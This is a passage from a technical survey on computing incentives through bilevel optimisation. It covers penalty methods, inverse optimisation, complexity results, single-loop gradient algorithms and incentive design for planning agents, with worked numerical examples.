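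A penalty can also help in the two-road example, where a designer following the hypergradient gets stuck at tolls of 2 and 0. The drivers' equilibrium minimises a potential, x1²/2 + x2²/2 + p1x1 + p2x2, so the designer can penalise the amount by which the potential exceeds its minimum. When everyone is on road 2, moving a little traffic to road 1 lowers total travel time at a rate of 2 and raises the potential at a rate of 1. With a penalty weight of 1, the calculation therefore moves some traffic to road 1. It then reduces the toll difference to bring the drivers' real response closer to the planned one, and eventually reaches equal tolls. With a weight of 2 or more, it stays stuck. A designer may therefore do better to start with a small weight and raise it later, even though only large weights make the forecast of behaviour accurate in general.

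### The BOME update

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *BOME! Bilevel Optimization Made Easy*, propose a method that recalculates the penalty weight at every step. Let f be the designer's loss, g the agent's loss, θ the incentives and x the agent's planned action. Each iteration does the following:

1. Starting from the current x, take T steps of gradient descent on the agent's loss to get an approximate best response x̂. The default is T = 10.
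2. Estimate the shortfall as q̂(θ, x) = g(θ, x) − g(θ, x̂), treating x̂ as a constant.
3. Move θ and x together by −ξ(∇f + λ∇q̂), where ξ is the step size and λ = max(η − ∇f·∇q̂/‖∇q̂‖², 0), with η = 0.5 by default.

The formula for λ gives the direction closest to the designer's preferred one among those that reduce the shortfall at a rate of at least η‖∇q̂‖². If the preferred direction already does so, λ is zero.

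Suppose the designer taxing the single firm has set the tax at p = 4 and the planned draw at x = 5. The firm's best response to that tax is to draw 4, which the designer computes exactly. If the designer only wanted to increase revenue, it would raise both p and x. The gradient of its loss −px is (−5, −4) and that of the shortfall is (1, 2), so λ = 0.5 + 13/5 = 3.1. With a step size of 0.1, the tax rises to 4.19 and the planned draw falls to 4.78. The shortfall drops from 1 to 0.77, and the calculated revenue px stays at about 20.

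The convergence theorem uses a measure of how far a point is from a solution:

min over λ ≥ 0 of ‖∇f + λ∇q‖², plus q.

It assumes that f and g are smooth and bounded, with bounded gradients, that the agent has one best response, and that ‖∇_x g‖² is at least a fixed multiple of the shortfall. With T large enough and a suitable step size, the smallest value of the measure over K iterations is at most of order K^(−1/4) + e^(−bT), where b is a positive constant. Reducing the first term tenfold may therefore take 10,000 times as many iterations. If the planned action starts close enough to the best response, the first term improves to K^(−1/3), and 1,000 times as many iterations are enough.

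For the single firm, the measure equals 45 at the exact solution, p = 6 and x = 3, because ∇q is zero there, but only about 0.0009 at the nearby point in the last row of the table. The theorem therefore describes points that approach a solution, and they may approach a stationary point that is not the best incentive. For problems where the agent has several local optima, Ye and colleagues prove a similar result that compares the agent only with the local optimum that gradient descent would reach. An agent who could find a better action elsewhere would not behave as the calculation assumes.

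Most of the BOME experiments concern machine learning, for example choosing how much weight to give each training image when half the labels are random. BOME matched or beat other bilevel methods in these experiments, and T = 1 often worked. Wei and colleagues apply the method to their side-payment problem. Since the agents plan independently, the designer can add up their individual shortfalls and use a single constraint.

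### Fixing the behaviour first

If the designer already knows what it wants the agents to do, the problem is no longer nested. The designer can put the target into the optimality conditions as a constant and solve for the incentives. This is inverse optimisation, which *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) describes as finding the parameters of a decision problem that make given decisions optimal. The affine rule of Vasileiou and colleagues works this way, because it calculates the slope of the charge from the agent's marginal cost at the target.

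Consider an agent that minimises a linear cost c·x subject to Ax ≥ b. To make a feasible target x̂ optimal at the smallest total change in costs, the designer solves

minimise ‖θ − c‖ subject to Aᵀλ = θ, λ ≥ 0, λ·(Ax̂ − b) = 0.

Here θ is the vector of costs after incentives, and λ contains the multipliers on the agent's constraints. The last equation is a complementarity condition, but it is linear in λ because x̂ is fixed. If the designer measures the change in costs by the sum or the maximum of the absolute changes, the whole problem is a linear program, as Chan and colleagues explain, crediting Ahuja and Orlin (2001).

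Suppose a city wants a carrier of hazardous materials to use a ring road that takes 13 minutes. The carrier prefers two faster routes, which both cross a bridge (6 minutes) and then follow either Main Street (4 minutes) or Canal Street (5 minutes). Tolling the streets separately would require tolls worth 3 minutes on Main Street and 2 on Canal Street, a total of 5. A toll of 3 on the bridge raises both routes to at least 13 minutes, and the linear program finds this smaller total. At exactly 3, the carrier is indifferent between the ring road and Main Street, so a pessimistic designer would charge slightly more.

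Such tolls always exist when the target is the least risky route, the carriers have the same costs and traffic does not affect travel times. If r is the risk on a road and c its travel time, the city can set the toll at kr − c, where k is a positive constant. A carrier's cost on every road is then k times the risk, so its cheapest route is also the least risky. If every road carries some risk, a large enough k makes all the tolls positive. The city can use inverse optimisation to look for smaller tolls with the same effect.

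An operator who wants revenue has no such target. In *A Bilevel Model of Taxation and Its Application to Optimal Pricing*, Lotito, Lebacque and Quadrat (2004) describe the trade-off for a private road network, where tolls must be high enough to earn good income but not so high that drivers avoid the tolled roads. Suppose a toll road saves 6 minutes for 100 drivers and 3 minutes for another 150. A toll of 3 earns 750, but a toll slightly above 3 earns only about 300 because the 150 drivers leave. Revenue then rises to 600 at a toll of 6 and falls to zero above that.

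With one toll road, the operator only has to check one toll for each group of drivers. With several roads, it can find the best tolls by linear programming once it has chosen a route for each group, but the number of possible route assignments grows exponentially. *A Bilevel Model of Taxation and Its Application to Optimal Highway Pricing* (Labbé, Marcotte and Savard, 1998) proved that the general problem is NP-complete, although some special cases can be solved in polynomial time.

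### How hard the rewritten problems are

A bilevel problem is still hard to solve after it is rewritten as a single level, even if every objective and constraint is linear. We can show this by encoding a standard hard problem, 3-SAT, which is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The designer chooses a number x_i between 0 and 1 for each statement, where 1 means true, and this clause becomes the constraint x_A + (1 − x_B) + x_C ≥ 1. For each statement, an agent then picks the largest y_i that exceeds neither x_i nor 1 − x_i, so y_i is zero only if x_i is 0 or 1. A designer who minimises the sum of the y_i can therefore reach zero exactly when all the clauses can be true together, so bilevel linear programming is NP-hard.

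Settling for a local optimum doesn't help, because even recognising one is NP-hard. To show this, we can replace every 1 in the construction with a scale t ≥ 0, so that x_i lies between 0 and t, and have the designer minimise Σy_i − t/2. At t = 0, all the variables and the objective are zero. If the clauses are satisfiable, the designer can reach −t/2 with any small positive t, so the starting point is not a local optimum. If they are not satisfiable, the y_i add up to at least t, because with a smaller sum the designer could satisfy every clause by rounding each x_i to 0 or t. The objective is then at least t/2, so the starting point is optimal. Checking whether the starting point is a local optimum therefore requires solving 3-SAT.

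The problem is also harder when the agents' game has several equilibria. An optimistic designer must find the best equilibrium even if it has only one incentive to offer, and finding the Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard for two players. Approximate equilibria, in which no agent can gain more than a small ε by deviating, are easier to find. *Inapproximability of NP-Complete Variants of Nash Equilibrium* (2011) explains that exhaustive search finds one in time n^(O(log n/ε²)) when each player has n actions. This is quasi-polynomial time, slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential. The paper also shows that finding an approximate equilibrium with a nearly maximal payoff is at least as hard as finding a large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network, which is a well-studied problem.

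Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani's *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2016) gave a sharper lower bound of roughly n^(log n) time for a similar problem. The proof assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) time, for some constant c > 0. In October 2026, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic refuted ETH with algorithms found by their models. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also counts the satisfying assignments. OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) time, according to Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity.

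| Problem | Running time excluded | Assumption | Assumption after October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving a bilevel linear program or recognising a local optimum | Polynomial | P ≠ NP | Unaffected |
| Setting tolls for revenue | Polynomial | P ≠ NP | Unaffected |
| Best Nash equilibrium | Polynomial | P ≠ NP | Unaffected |
| Nearly best approximate equilibrium | Polynomial | Hidden groups are hard to find | Unaffected |
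| Nearly best approximate equilibrium | Much below n^(log n) | ETH | False |
| Any approximate equilibrium | Much below n^(log n) | ETH for PPAD | Not refuted |

The NP-hardness results still hold because the new algorithms are far from polynomial. The bound of Deligkas and colleagues is no longer supported, but the refutation does not give a faster way to find good equilibria. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which excludes only running times of 2^(L^(1−δ)) for formulas of length L and any fixed δ > 0. The paper shows that many ETH-based bounds still hold under this hypothesis, with slightly smaller exponents. Quasi-polynomial bounds usually come from translating a formula of size m into a game with about 2^(√m) actions. If the proof for nearly best equilibria has this form, the older hypothesis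 would still exclude n^((log n)^(1−δ)) time.

The refutation changes nothing yet for a designer solving actual problems. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm just runs an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large.

The last row of the table concerns the lower level. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, showed that for some fixed ε, finding even one approximate equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial time. The proof assumes a version of ETH for PPAD, a class of problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, extend the bound to every fixed ε below 1 when payoffs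 lie between 0 and 1 and the game has enough players. They note that the new 3-SAT algorithms do not directly contradict the assumption, because its original wording already allows savings of that size. In a general game, a designer may therefore be unable to predict in reasonable time how agents will respond to even one incentive. Strongly monotone games avoid this obstacle, because gradient steps converge to their only equilibrium if the step size is small enough.

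## Gradient methods for choosing incentives

If gradient steps lead the agents to their only equilibrium, the designer can also use gradient steps to search for a good incentive. The basic method has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the designer fixes an incentive and simulates the agents' adjustments until they reach equilibrium. In the outer loop, the designer computes the hypergradient at that equilibrium, moves the incentive slightly in the direction that improves its objective, and runs the inner loop again.

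Suppose the designer wants to maximize revenue from taxing the two fishing firms. With no tax, the firms draw 8 units in total, so revenue rises at a rate of 8 per unit of tax. With a step size of 0.25, the designer raises the tax to 2. Each firm now draws 3.33 units in equilibrium and the hypergradient is 5.33, so the next step raises the tax to 3.33. The step after that raises it to 4.22. Each step removes a third of the remaining distance to the best tax, 6.

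### What a round costs

The designer can compute the equilibrium's response in two ways. The first, implicit differentiation, applies the sensitivity formula derived earlier, which uses the matrix D_x v of effects between every pair of actions. With 10,000 actions, this matrix can have 100 million entries. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Hierarchy-Free Approximation for Bilevel Programs With Equilibrium Constraints*, point out that even storing the matrix may be impractical in large problems.

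The other way, called unrolling, treats the simulation as one long formula and differentiates it step by step with the chain rule. Suppose each simulated firm changes its draw by 0.1 times its marginal payoff in every step. One more unit of tax then lowers a firm's draw by 0.1 after one step, by 0.17 after two and by almost 1/3 after twenty. Unrolling needs no matrix inverse, but the software has to store every step to differentiate it, and a slow simulation may take thousands of steps. If the agents' actions are limited, each step may also require solving a small optimisation problem to bring the actions back within the limits.

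With either method, the designer waits for an equilibrium before every change in the incentive, even at the start, when the incentive is far from right and a rough direction for the change would be enough.

### Stopping the inner loop early

The designer can reduce computation by differentiating only the last few steps of the simulation, or by running only a few steps from the agents' previous state. The designer then counts only part of the agents' response. In the fishing example, T steps capture a share 1 − 0.7^T of that response. The table shows the outcome for the revenue-maximising designer.

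| Steps differentiated | Share of response counted | Final tax | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 9.23 | 17.0 |
| 2 | 51% | 7.95 | 21.5 |
| 5 | 83% | 6.55 | 23.8 |
| 10 | 97% | 6.09 | 24.0 |
| All | 100% | 6 | 24 |

A designer who counts only 30% of the fall in the firms' draws sets the tax too high. The outer loop converges to a tax of 9.23, where the firms are in equilibrium and the designer's estimate of the hypergradient is zero, so running it for longer doesn't correct the error.

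A similar shortcut for implicit differentiation replaces the inverse matrix with the first few terms of an infinite series. In this example, keeping T terms gives exactly the taxes in the table.

The error does not always matter. A designer maximising joint earnings would still reach the correct tax of 3, because the hypergradient then has no direct term and the shortcut shrinks all of it by the same factor. This may partly explain why such shortcuts, which are popular in machine learning, often work well there. But the error does matter when the incentive enters the objective directly, as with revenue or costly subsidies.

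### One step each

Liu and colleagues avoid both the long inner loop and the bias. In their algorithm, the agents and the designer take turns, and each moves only one step at a time. Iteration k starts from incentives θ_k and actions x_k and goes as follows:

1. Each agent i receives v̂_i, a possibly noisy estimate of its marginal payoff at θ_k and x_k.
2. Each agent takes one step of mirror descent. It chooses the new action x_i that maximises v̂_i·x_i − B_i/β_k, where B_i measures how far x_i is from its current action and β_k is the agents' step size.
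3. The designer solves (D_x v)ᵀw = ∇_x f and computes g = ∇_θ f − (D_θ v)ᵀw, with everything evaluated at θ_k and the new actions.
4. The designer moves the incentives against g with step size α_k. If this takes them outside the permitted set Θ, it uses the nearest permitted point.

When B_i is half the squared distance, step 2 is an ordinary gradient step that adds β_k·v̂_i to the action. The agents can have different step sizes, as long as each is a fixed multiple of β_k. In step 3, the designer applies the earlier hypergradient formula to actions that are not yet an equilibrium.

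Here is the algorithm for the revenue-maximising designer, starting from no tax and draws of 4. The feedback has no noise, so fixed step sizes of 0.1 for the firms and 0.25 for the designer are good enough.

| Iteration | Draw per firm | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.80 | 3.57 |
| 5 | 2.87 | 6.04 |
| 8 | 2.23 | 6.51 |
| 20 | 1.99 | 5.99 |

By the fifth iteration the tax is almost right, but the firms are still drawing far more than they eventually will at that rate. The designer therefore overestimates the gain from a higher tax and raises it too far. As the firms catch up, the estimate improves and the tax comes back down.

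The process can settle only at a correct solution. The actions stop changing only when every marginal payoff is zero, which means the agents are in equilibrium, and at equilibrium the formula in step 3 gives the true hypergradient. Differentiating a single step instead, as in the first row of the earlier table, would have led the same loop to a tax of 9.23.

### Why the error fades

To guarantee that the process settles despite noise, Liu and colleagues shrink both step sizes over time:

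α_k = α/(k + 1) and β_k = β/(k + 1)^(2/3).

The designer's steps shrink faster than the agents'. After 1,000 iterations, the ratio of the designer's step to the agents' is about a tenth of its starting value, so the equilibrium the agents are moving toward shifts less and less.

The exponents come from balancing two sources of error in the squared distance between the agents' actions and the equilibrium for the current incentives. Each step by the agents removes a fraction of this squared distance proportional to β_k, while noise in their feedback adds an amount proportional to β_k². The designer's step also moves the equilibrium by a distance of at most order α_k, which adds an amount of order α_k²/β_k. With the chosen step sizes, both additions are of order k^(−4/3). The agents remove a fraction of order k^(−2/3) at each step, so the squared distance falls to order k^(−2/3). The squared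 error in the designer's hypergradient is at most a fixed multiple of the squared distance, so it shrinks at least as fast.

Under the theorem for unconstrained games, the expected squared distance between the designer's incentive and the best one is also at most of order k^(−2/3), so getting ten times closer may take 1,000 times as many iterations. The small example above, which has no noise, converges much faster.

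The most demanding assumption is that the designer's loss at equilibrium is strongly convex in the incentives. The loss must curve upward by at least some fixed amount μ in every direction, so the size of the hypergradient is at least μ times the distance to the best incentive. The proof uses this to show that each step by the designer reduces the squared distance by a fraction of order μα_k. The two-road example violates the assumption because its loss has a flat region. The revenue problem satisfies it, because the designer's loss is −2p(12 − p)/3, whose second derivative is 4/3 for every tax up to 12.

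Liu and colleagues also assume that the agents' feedback is right on average and has bounded variance, and that the agents' payoffs push them towards the equilibrium from any starting point, more strongly the further away they are. Each agent needs only its own feedback, so in principle the algorithm could run on real drivers from day to day, with weather and special events adding noise to their feedback. The drivers would then have to pay every toll tried along the way. The designer needs more information than the agents, since step 3 uses the derivatives of all their marginal payoffs.

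### When agents divide a fixed total

When drivers split among routes, or an agent randomises among a few actions, the shares add up to one. For these cases, Liu and colleagues use a version of mirror descent that multiplies each share by exp(β_k × the option's payoff) and then rescales the shares to sum to one again.

This rule reacts slowly when a share is tiny. Suppose a route carries one driver for every million on the alternative, and a change in tolls gives it a constant one-minute advantage. With a step size of 0.1, the two routes would take 138 steps to reach equal traffic. A share of exactly zero would never grow. The designer's formula is based on the same multiplication, so it misleadingly predicts almost no response from a nearly empty route.

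The remedy is to mix the agents' shares with an equal split after every step. The new shares are (1 − ν_k) times the old ones plus ν_k times the equal split, where ν_k = ν/(k + 1)^(4/7). The agents' step size becomes β/(k + 1)^(2/7). Liu and colleagues state a rate of k^(−2/7) for the squared distance to the best incentive, so getting ten times closer may take ten million times as many iterations. The theorem gives the designer's step size as α/(k + 1)^(1/2), but one inequality in the proof requires the faster decay α/(k + 1).

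### Tests on taxes and tolls

In the first test, 100 firms sell the same good at a price of 100 minus their total output. Each unit costs between 1 and 2 to produce, and the firms with the lowest costs pollute the most. The designer sets a separate tax rate for each firm to maximise welfare, which is the buyers' benefit minus production costs and pollution damage. Liu and colleagues compared their algorithm with two double-loop methods, using the same starting points, step sizes and tolerances for all three.

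| Method | Total time (seconds) | Iterations | Time per iteration (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double loop, unrolling | 71.56 | 519 | 137.89 |
| Double loop, implicit differentiation | 11.29 | 626 | 18.04 |
| Single loop | 2.09 | 813 | 2.57 |

The single loop needed the most iterations because it often adjusted the taxes using rough information. But each iteration took only a seventh as long as with implicit differentiation because it skipped the inner loop, so the algorithm finished in less than a fifth of the time. It still has to solve a linear system in every iteration, which is easy with 100 firms but could take up most of the running time with many more.

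The theorem also does not cover this test, although the algorithm still reached the required precision. In the test's welfare formula, costs and damage rise linearly with each firm's output, and only the buyers' benefit, which depends on total output, is curved. Shifting output from one firm to another therefore changes welfare at a constant rate, so the designer's loss cannot be strongly convex in 100 separate tax rates.

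The second test sets tolls on 20 roads of the Sioux Falls network, a standard test case in transport research, to minimise total travel time. The designer cannot toll the other roads. Drivers choose routes with some randomness, as in a quantal response equilibrium, and receive noisy feedback about their costs. Liu and colleagues ran each of four settings ten times. The table shows how fast each quantity shrinks with the iteration number k.

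| Designer's step | Agents' step | Mixing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| k^(−1/2) | k^(−2/7) | k^(−4/7) | Fastest and most stable |
| k^(−1/2) | k^(−1) | k^(−4/7) | Worse |
| k^(−1) | k^(−1) | k^(−1) | Worse |
| k^(−1/2) | k^(−2/7) | None | Fails after a few iterations |

Without mixing, some routes emptied too early and the algorithm broke down. In the second setting, the agents' steps shrink faster than the designer's, so the tolls change increasingly fast relative to the traffic they are supposed to respond to. The best setting uses the theorem's stated step size for the designer, which the proof does not fully support. Its success is evidence from one network and does not confirm the theorem.

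### Bracketing the best result

These methods don't measure how much better another incentive might be. Li and colleagues replace the two-level problem with two single-level problems, whose solutions give upper and lower bounds on the best result the designer can achieve. They call their method hierarchy-free because neither problem requires differentiating an equilibrium.

In the "T-step Cournot game", the designer and the agents choose simultaneously. The agents are in equilibrium given the designer's choice, but the designer looks ahead only T steps along the agents' path of adjustment. The designer does no better than in the original bilevel problem, because it could have brought about the same equilibrium there. In the "T-step monopoly model", the designer also chooses the agents' starting actions, and the agents then take T steps in their own interest. The designer does at least as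 well as in the original problem, because it could start the agents at their equilibrium.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with Stackelberg's two-firm model, which is the untaxed fishing example in different units. Firm 1 acts as the designer and earns 18 by committing to its draw first, as before. The table shows how the bracket narrows when firm 2 adjusts its draw by 0.4 times its marginal payoff at each step.

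| Steps T | Cournot game (lower bound) | Monopoly model (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 17.85 | 21.60 |
| 2 | 17.99 | 18.72 |
| 3 | 18.00 | 18.14 |

In the monopoly model, firm 1 orders firm 2 to catch nothing. If firm 2 takes no further steps, firm 1 has the fishing ground to itself. Each step firm 2 takes in its own interest removes four fifths of the order's remaining effect, so the excess over 18 falls to a fifth of its previous value.

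For the revenue-maximising designer, the method's T-step Cournot game gives exactly the same taxes as the earlier shortcut of differentiating T steps. Those taxes are biased, but the monopoly model gives an upper bound on the revenue any tax could bring in. With ten steps, and if the firms' draws can't exceed 6, that bound is 25.4. A designer collecting 24.0 with a tax of 6.09 would therefore know that no other tax could increase revenue by more than about 6%.

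Li and colleagues prove that both gaps shrink exponentially in T, while the computation per iteration grows only linearly. The proof assumes a strongly monotone game and, like the single-loop theorem, a designer's loss that is strongly convex in the incentives. The upper bound also depends on finding the global optimum of the monopoly model. If a gradient method got stuck at a local optimum instead, the resulting bound would be too low, and the designer might stop searching too soon.

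The bracket may never shrink to a single value if the agents have several equilibria. In one example, the designer chooses x between 0.5 and 1, and the agent is equally happy with any y within 0.25 of x. The designer's loss is (x + y − 1)², which could be zero with x = y = 0.5. But if the agent starts at y = 0.75, it has no reason to move, because 0.75 is within 0.25 of every x the designer can choose. The designer's best choice is then x = 0.5, which leaves a loss of 0.0625 however many steps T the designer looks ahead.

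Li and colleagues suggest solving the monopoly model first and starting the Cournot calculation from its solution, which makes the designer optimistic in the sense used earlier. In a test problem with many equilibria, starting from the monopoly solution gave a nearly optimal result at T = 1, while a fixed starting point left a noticeable gap even at T = 70. They have not proved that this works in general.

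### Training a network to propose incentives

All the methods so far solve one problem at a time. A designer who faces many similar games, or games with many equilibria, might prefer to train a neural network once and reuse it. Thoma and colleagues take this approach, which they call deep incentive design.

Thoma and colleagues use two networks. The first, the generator, takes a description of a problem and outputs payments or payoffs. The second takes the resulting game and predicts its maximum-entropy correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium, following the selection rule described earlier. They first train the second network on random games and then freeze it. To train the generator, they calculate the designer's loss at the predicted equilibrium, pass the gradient back through the frozen network, and adjust only the generator.

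The frozen network replaces both the inner loop and the sensitivity formula, and the method does not require a unique Nash equilibrium. Both networks treat agents and actions symmetrically, so relabelling the agents or actions in the input only relabels the output. This lets a single generator handle two-agent games with 2 to 16 actions per agent. Training a generator took between 6 and 15 hours on one graphics processor, but a trained generator can propose incentives for a new game almost immediately. The computation required is proportional to the number of combinations of actions. Two agents with 16 actions each have 256 combinations, but five such agents have more than a million, so the method cannot yet handle problems close in size to the 100-firm tax problem.

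Thoma and colleagues tested it on three tasks:

- **Contracts.** Two agents take hidden actions, and the designer pays them for results under limited liability. In one example, a father comes home to a Christmas tree that is standing, missing or burnt down, and doesn't know which of his two children helped.
- **Scheduling.** Two agents each choose a machine for their job. The designer taxes their choices so that the last machine finishes sooner.
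- **Inverse equilibrium.** The designer receives a target distribution over joint actions and has to construct a game whose selected equilibrium matches it.

They evaluated each proposal twice, once with the frozen network's prediction and once with a conventional solver that computes the selected equilibrium to high precision. They also ran a local search from the generator's proposal to check whether small changes would improve it. The percentages in the table are the share of proposals that left the designer no worse off than doing nothing. For the inverse task, the score is the distance from the target, and a game that produces a uniform distribution scores 0.400.

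| Task and equilibrium | Frozen network | Exact solver | Exact solver, after local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts, correlated (gain) | 0.25 (79%) | 0.05 (52%) | 0.29 (93%) |
| Contracts, coarse correlated (gain) | 0.33 (83%) | 0.20 (75%) | 0.52 (97%) |
| Scheduling, correlated (change in finishing time) | −0.339 (88%) | −0.096 (57%) | −0.352 (75%) |
| Scheduling, coarse correlated (change in finishing time) | −0.211 (99%) | −0.050 (84%) | −0.077 (97%) |
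| Inverse, correlated (distance) | 0.056 | 0.175 | 0.133 |
| Inverse, coarse correlated (distance) | 0.043 | 0.071 | 0.028 |

The proposals beat doing nothing on average even under the exact solver, so the gradients through the frozen network carry useful information. But most of the apparent gain often disappears under exact evaluation. For contracts with correlated equilibria, the gain falls from 0.25 to 0.05, and the share of contracts that leave the designer no worse off than offering none falls from 79% to 52%.

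Thoma and colleagues suggest that the generator may be exploiting errors in the frozen network. Training rewards any payments that score well, even if they do so only because the predicted equilibrium is wrong. The contract and scheduling tasks support this explanation, because the frozen network is too optimistic on average in all four cases. Errors that were as often unfavourable as favourable would make individual scores unreliable without raising the average. The inverse task is weaker evidence, because once a predicted equilibrium is close to the target, almost any error increases the true distance.

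Alternatively, even without any exploitation, the frozen network may predict poorly because the generator's games are unlike the random games it was trained on. Comparing its accuracy on the two kinds of games would help to distinguish these explanations. In either case, training the generator further does not correct the frozen network, whereas in the single-loop algorithm the agents keep moving towards the true equilibrium and so correct the designer's estimate. Thoma and colleagues propose continuing to train the network on the generator's games.

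In the local search, small changes to the correlated-equilibrium contracts raised the exact gain from 0.05 to 0.29, so the weak results are not due to a limit of the problems themselves. These games are also small enough for a designer to check each proposal with the exact solver before using it, and to offer nothing if the proposal would do harm. This check still relies on the maximum-entropy rule, and real agents may settle on a different equilibrium.

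## Agents who plan or learn over many steps

An agent such as a lorry driver, a household or a robot makes a series of decisions, each of which changes its later options. The standard model of such an agent is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent chooses an action in its current state, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probability of each new state depends only on the current state and the action. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. A discount factor of, say, 0.9 makes a reward worth a tenth less for each step of delay. In a Markov game, several agents share the environment, and each one's rewards and next state can depend on what the others do. In both models, an agent responds to an incentive by choosing a whole policy rather than a single action.

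### One payment, many decisions

Suppose a lorry driver earns 10 for a delivery and discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. The designer wants the driver to pass a checkpoint on the way. The direct road takes two steps, so at the start it is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. The other road reaches the checkpoint after two steps and the customer after three, so it is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. A bonus b at the checkpoint, which the driver collects two steps after choosing a road, raises that value to 7.29 + 0.81b. The driver then prefers the checkpoint road when b is above 1.

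The bonus can also change what the driver does after reaching the checkpoint. Suppose the lorry can circle round and return to the checkpoint in two steps. For a driver at the checkpoint, delivering is worth 9, while one more lap followed by the delivery is worth 0.81(b + 9). The lap is better if b is above 2.11. The driver faces the same choice after every lap, so it keeps circling and never delivers. The designer therefore needs a bonus between 1 and 2.11.

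The designer could stop the circling by charging the driver for leaving the checkpoint, so that the bonus and the charge cancel out after discounting. But then the driver would have no reason to go there. As Mguni, Sison and colleagues (2019) point out in *Coordinating the Crowd*, payments that cancel in this way don't change a game's equilibria. At most, they help agents settle on a better equilibrium.

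The best policy is also rarely unique. At b = 1 the driver is indifferent between the roads, and a driver who takes the direct road can plan any action at the checkpoint, because it never gets there. The sensitivity formula from earlier sections therefore has no single response to differentiate. Shen and colleagues add that total reward is not concave in the policy, so the usual conditions for the formula do not hold. The designer also has to solve the driver's entire planning problem to evaluate even one bonus.

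### Side payments to independent planners

Wei and colleagues let the designer pay agent i an amount x(i, s, a) whenever it takes action a in state s. The agents do not affect one another, but the designer's reward depends on their combined actions. The designer applies BOME, with a single constraint on the agents' total shortfall.

The gradient of this constraint depends on how often the agent expects to collect each payment. Adding one unit to a payment raises a policy's value by the expected discounted number of times the agent collects that payment under the policy. If this number is higher for the planned policy than for the agent's best policy, raising the payment reduces the shortfall.

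The method converges to a stationary point, which may not be the best plan. In an example from the paper, two agents each prefer a different goal. The designer earns 5 if one agent goes to the other's goal, and 6 if both do. Agent 1 needs a payment of 1 to switch, and agent 2 needs a payment of 2.

| Payment to agent 1 | Payment to agent 2 | Designer's reward | Reward minus payments |
|---|---|---|---|
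| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 |

All four rows are stationary points. For example, a designer who offers nothing has no reason to offer 0.1, because that would cost 0.1 and change nobody's plan.

In a simulation, two robots with unreliable steering cross a 6 × 6 grid. Each earns 10 at its main goal and 8 at a lesser goal, and the designer wants both to choose their lesser goals. Wei and colleagues always started with payments of 2 per robot but tried three initial plans for the robots' behaviour. The objective in the last column subtracts a tenth of the payments offered, whether or not a robot collects them.

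| Initial plan | Final payments | Designer's reward | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robots' own best policies | 1.62 and 1.82 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| The policies best for the designer | 3.23 and 4.36 | 9.70 | 8.94 |
| One robot likely to reach a lesser goal, the other unlikely | 3.23 and 0.51 | 2.12 | 1.75 |

The method gave the worst result when it started from what the robots would actually do. A designer should therefore run it from several starting plans, including the designer's preferred one.

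The final policies were almost best responses, with a total shortfall below 0.0003. But the design is optimistic in that it assumes a robot with several equally good policies will choose the one the designer prefers. A robot trained differently might settle on another. Wei and colleagues leave the pessimistic version of the problem to future work.

Their convergence proof also relies on BOME's condition that the agents' squared gradient is at least a fixed multiple of their shortfall. That condition is doubtful here, and Shen and colleagues knew of no such uniform bound for planning problems. It can fail for softmax policies, one of the two kinds the proof covers, which make the probability of each action proportional to the exponential of an adjustable number. Suppose one action earns 1 and another earns 0, and the agent picks the first with probability p. Its shortfall is 1 − p, while the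 slope it follows is p(1 − p). At p = 0.01, the squared slope is about 0.0001 and the shortfall is 0.99, and the ratio of the squared slope to the shortfall goes to zero as p does. Keeping the adjustable numbers within a fixed range would restore the condition, though the multiple might be tiny.

### Smoothing the response

*Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* (Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues, 2024) makes the best policy unique by adding the entropy bonus that earlier produced quantal responses. The probability π of an action is then proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the value of taking the action and continuing optimally, and λ is the weight on entropy. When an incentive changes slightly, the change in π is π/λ times the difference between the change in the action's Q and the average change in Q over the agent's choices in that state. The designer can compute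 this without inverting a matrix.

A unique response can still give the designer little guidance. If the lorry cannot circle, a driver with λ = 0.1 takes the checkpoint road 0.03% of the time without a bonus and 50% of the time with a bonus of 1. At zero bonus the hypergradient exists but is so small that a designer following it would barely change the bonus. With λ = 1, the driver takes that road 31% of the time without a bonus, which gives the designer a clear signal, but this driver chooses much more randomly.

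In this framework, one incentive applies to many agents with different goals or circumstances, each solving its own planning problem. The designer estimates the hypergradient from the paths the agents take, so it does not need to know how they learned. After T steps of size α, the expected squared hypergradient is of order

1/(αT) + α + δ,

where δ bounds how far the agents are from their best policies. Shrinking α in proportion to 1/√T removes the first two terms, but the third remains unless the agents improve as well. The incentives therefore carry over to any training method that gets close to the same smoothed policy. As before, the designer is only sure of reaching a stationary point.

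The noise in these estimates can help. In one test, an agent crosses four rooms towards one of two goals, and the designer uses small penalties to route it through a marked cell. For one goal, the shortest path is already close to the desired route. Only the method with noisy estimates also succeeded for the other goal, where another method that calculated the hypergradient exactly got stuck in a local optimum.

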